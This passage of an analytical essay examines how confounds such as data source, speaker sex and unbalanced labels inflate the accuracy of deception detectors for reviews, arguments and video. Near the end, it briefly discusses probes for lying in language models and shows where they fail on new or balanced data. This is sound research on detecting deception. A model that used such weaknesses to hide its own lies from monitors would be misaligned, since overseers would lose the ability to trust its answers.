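|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners on Prolific | Owners on Prolific | Neither | 60.3% | 69.9% |
| Non-owners on Prolific | Owners on Prolific | Ownership | 66.2% | 74.2% |
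| Owners on Prolific | Amazon customers | Source | 86.9% | 84.4% |
| Non-owners on Prolific | Amazon customers | Both | 88.1% | 87.8% |

Soldner and colleagues report that the confounders inflated accuracy by 6% to 46% relative to the lower accuracy, which is 4 to 28 percentage points. Removing both confounders cut the classifier's margin over chance from 38 points to 10 for positive reviews and from 38 to 20 for negative reviews.

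The source of the reviews mattered far more than ownership. The classifier could tell genuine Prolific reviews from genuine Amazon reviews about as accurately as it could tell fake Prolific reviews from genuine Amazon ones. Soldner and colleagues suggest that some Amazon reviews were fake, which would make the second comparison harder. That is possible, since sellers have found ways around Amazon's verification, but a strong trivial attribute can almost completely hide a weak deception cue even if every Amazon review is genuine. If the signs of source and the signs of lying are independent and follow bell curves, adding the signs of lying to an 85% accurate source detector would raise its accuracy by only about one percentage point for positive reviews and three for negative ones.

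In the words behind these scores, a sign of a review's source can look like a sign of lying. Among genuine reviews, "smartphone" was more common on Prolific than on Amazon. When all the fake reviews came from Prolific and all the genuine ones from Amazon, "smartphone" became one of the strongest signs of a fake. This happened even though the researchers had already removed features that never varied within a group, such as Amazon's own phrases.

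Even the 60% and 70% may not be entirely due to lying. Participants wrote about the phone they liked most and the one they liked least, so an honest positive review was about a favourite phone and a fake positive review was about a disliked one. "iPhone" was more common in honest positive reviews, perhaps because many participants liked iPhones. Honest negative reviews used the past tense more, and fake ones used the present tense more. People may have given up the phones they disliked and still be using the ones they liked, which would produce this difference even if lying had no effect on language. The difference in tense might also explain why negative reviews were easier to classify. A stricter experiment would compare honest and fake reviews of the same model by people who disagree about it.

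### One truth and one lie from each writer

Collecting equal numbers of truths and lies from each person prevents any fixed personal attribute from predicting the label. A rule based on sex, age, education or identity gives the same answer for all of a person's statements, so it is right about half of them.

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* used this design for two of its three text collections. Participants read five pairs of opposing claims, such as that camels' humps store fat or that they store water. They chose the claim they believed most strongly, confirmed their choice and explained it. They then wrote one argument for the claim and one for its opposite, in random order. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe it, whether or not it was factually correct. This produced 968 German and 804 English texts. The third collection, of 1,031 German texts, used an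 earlier design that asked people for their beliefs only after they had written the argument.

Standard classifiers using linguistic features, neural networks trained on the texts, and large language models prompted for a verdict all performed close to chance on the three collections. With the best prompts, the language models usually reached an average F1 of 0.53 to 0.57, where random guessing gives about 0.5. On an older dataset of opinions about issues such as abortion and euthanasia, the trained classifiers reached 0.7 to 0.8. In both cases, the test topics were absent from the training data.

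The researchers suspect that the higher scores come from regularities in how the older data were collected. Fixed personal attributes are not an obvious explanation, because the opinion dataset contains arguments both for and against each participant's own view. The side argued might explain the scores instead. If most participants favoured legal abortion and legal euthanasia, arguing against legalisation would usually mean lying, and a classifier could apply that link to a new topic. The claims about camels and similar matters have no such political pattern.

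The results don't rule out that deception affects language. Someone trying to persuade may produce equally polished arguments for both sides, and the researchers note that lies with more at stake could look different. They found no linguistic feature significantly related to lying in any of the three collections, but the test could easily have missed weak cues. With 804 texts and a correction for about 100 features (an assumed number), a feature would need a correlation of about 0.12 with the label to reach significance. Such a feature could classify about 55% of the texts correctly on its own, slightly better than the average person. Comparing each writer's two texts would probably be more sensitive, because it would remove the large style differences between writers.

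### The average over 3,653 text models

The meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues is more favourable to text detectors. It combined 3,653 models tested on 97 datasets and estimated their average accuracy at 74.4% after adjusting for balanced labels, with a 95% interval of 71.2% to 77.4%. The adjustment does not balance sex, source or any other attribute.

The analysis also predicts an accuracy of 81.1% for models scored by cross-validation and 76.4% for models tested on a different dataset. These predictions average over datasets with balanced and unbalanced labels, so they can't be compared directly with the 74.4%. Testing on a different dataset reduced the odds of a correct answer by about a third. By that estimate, a model with 75% accuracy in cross-validation on balanced data would get about 67% on another balanced dataset (calculated from the published coefficient).

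That is evidence that the models learned something that transfers, because if every model relied only on quirks of its own dataset, accuracy on other balanced datasets should average about 50%. But only 24% of the 6,136 models in the wider review had such a test, and the analysis largely compares different models from different studies instead of comparing each model's accuracy on its own data and on new data. Researchers may also be more likely to publish transfer tests that succeed, and Loconte and colleagues couldn't use the standard checks for publication bias because most studies report accuracies without p-values.

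Accuracy also varies widely around the average. The analysis gives a heterogeneity of 99.6%, so almost none of the variation between models comes from chance in sampling the statements. Large test sets push this figure up, so the spread itself is more informative. Based on the published estimates, detectors in a new study on a new dataset could have a typical accuracy anywhere from about 32% to 95%, even with balanced labels (calculated, assuming a bell curve on the log-odds scale). The narrow interval around 74.4% describes the average over studies, so it doesn't help much in predicting how a particular detector will do.

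Some of the differences look like effects of confounding. Predicted accuracy was highest, at 96.5%, for data from mixed sources, although that figure is based on only six reports. Soldner and colleagues' results suggest one reason, which is that lies and truths can easily come from different sources when the data are mixed. Accuracy was also 5.7 points higher when labels relied on participants having followed instructions than when researchers could verify the labels. Loconte and colleagues suggest that instructions may separate truths and lies more cleanly. The instructions may also have created differences in the texts that have little to do with ordinary lying.

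These explanations are uncertain because studies that differ in one characteristic often differ in others. For the least reliable labels, the model predicts an accuracy of 12.8%, which would mean that reversing every answer gave 87.2%. Loconte and colleagues warn against taking this number literally, because nearly all those labels came from data collected on online platforms. Similar overlap could distort the other comparisons, including the one between cross-validation and new data.

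They also note that careful manual scoring of statements reaches about 70% accuracy, and they see a ceiling of 70% to 75% for detecting lies from words. The agreement between manual scoring and the automatic average doesn't establish that both methods measure the same thing, because the average includes the hotel reviews and other confounded datasets. Averaging inflated and uninflated scores could give a figure near 70% by coincidence.

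### Video detectors on other people's videos

The effect of changing datasets is easier to see for video and audio because researchers have trained the same systems on several collections. *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used 108 of the courtroom clips and three other datasets: the picture descriptions in Bag-of-Lies; 320 clips from MU3D, in which 80 people each told two truths and two lies; and 101 clips from Box of Lies, the talk-show game that Camara and colleagues also examined. It used Box of Lies only for testing.

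The table averages their results for three kinds of input: images of the face, measurements of expression and gaze, and the sound spectrum of the voice. The scores for training and testing on the same dataset come from cross-validation. (All the averages are calculated from the published scores.)

| Trained on | Tested on courtroom clips | Tested on Bag-of-Lies | Tested on MU3D | Tested on Box of Lies |
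|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtroom clips | 69.6% | 51.1% | 52.6% | 58.1% |
| Bag-of-Lies | 50.6% | 56.4% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MU3D | 57.6% | 51.6% | 55.6% | 56.1% |

The voice-based detector scored highest on the courtroom clips, at 75.8%. When Guo and colleagues trained it on all the courtroom clips and tested it on other datasets, it scored 46.8% on Bag-of-Lies, 52.2% on MU3D and 53.5% on Box of Lies.

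The change of training data alone accounts for less than half of this drop. Detectors trained on MU3D average only 55.6% on it, three points more than those trained on the courtroom clips. A detector needs about 55% on 320 independent clips to pass the binomial test, so even the detectors trained on MU3D barely pass on average. The courtroom clips seem far easier to classify than the others. High stakes may make courtroom lies more visible, but the dataset's known imbalances could produce the same result. MU3D has no such imbalance between speakers because everyone in it lies as often as they tell the truth.

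The scores on Box of Lies are probably no more encouraging. Guo and colleagues mention that its labels are unbalanced, and two accuracies recur in their results for this dataset, 58.42% and 41.58%. These correspond to 59 and 42 right answers out of 101, which is what constant answers would score if 59 of the clips shared a label. If so, the majority baseline is 58.4%, and the averages of 56% to 60% are no evidence of lie detection.

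Detectors trained on MU3D achieved 57.6% on the courtroom clips, even though they couldn't have learned from MU3D that women lie more than men. One detector based on emotional expression did better, at 66.4%, but two based on other inputs scored 46.7%, below chance. Some cue to lying may have carried over. But the scores could also vary this much if each detector responded differently to men and women, or to the two women with many clips, because the unbalanced test would then raise some scores and lower others. Separate scores for men and women would help to distinguish these explanations.

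Training on more datasets didn't solve the problem. When Guo and colleagues trained on two or three datasets and tested on another, average accuracy with a single type of input ranged from 50.5% to 56.7%. Combining images of the face with measurements of expression and gaze raised the best average to about 61%, but four of the seven tests behind each average used Box of Lies, where always giving the same answer would probably score 58.4%.

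### When a successful transfer misleads

A detector can do well on new data because the new data contain the same artefact. This could happen often in research on reviews. Another dataset that Loconte and colleagues list among the most reused combines genuine reviews from customers with fake ones from crowdworkers and employees. A classifier that had learned from the hotel reviews to recognise crowdworkers could do well on this dataset without detecting lies.

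Von Klinski and colleagues tested a did-you-lie probe for language models. It did well on role-playing data it had never seen, where true and false answers followed different prompts, as they had in its training data. It fell below chance when both kinds of answer followed the same role prompt. Testing on new data revealed this weakness only when the data was balanced.

Low scores on new data, like those of the five deception probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, are also ambiguous. A probe may have learned an artefact of its training data, or the new lies may have been of a different kind from those in its training data.

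Human lies vary enough that a real cue can fail on new data. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* describes research in which liars from individualistic cultures used fewer first-person pronouns than truth-tellers, while liars from collectivistic cultures used more. A detector that relied only on pronouns and learned one group's pattern would do worse than chance on the other group. Loconte and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on false opinions fell to chance accuracy when tested on false statements about future plans. Lying about an opinion is a different task from inventing a plan, and there is no strong reason to expect the same words to reveal both.

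Testing the attribute-only rule on the new dataset also makes a transfer result easier to interpret. If the detector succeeds where the rule fails, that attribute can't explain the result. The detector's success could still come from the attribute if the rule does well too. For example, the courtroom sex rule would be wrong more often than right on the talk-show game, so a courtroom-trained detector that clearly beat the majority baseline there would have to be using something other than the courtroom link between sex and lying.
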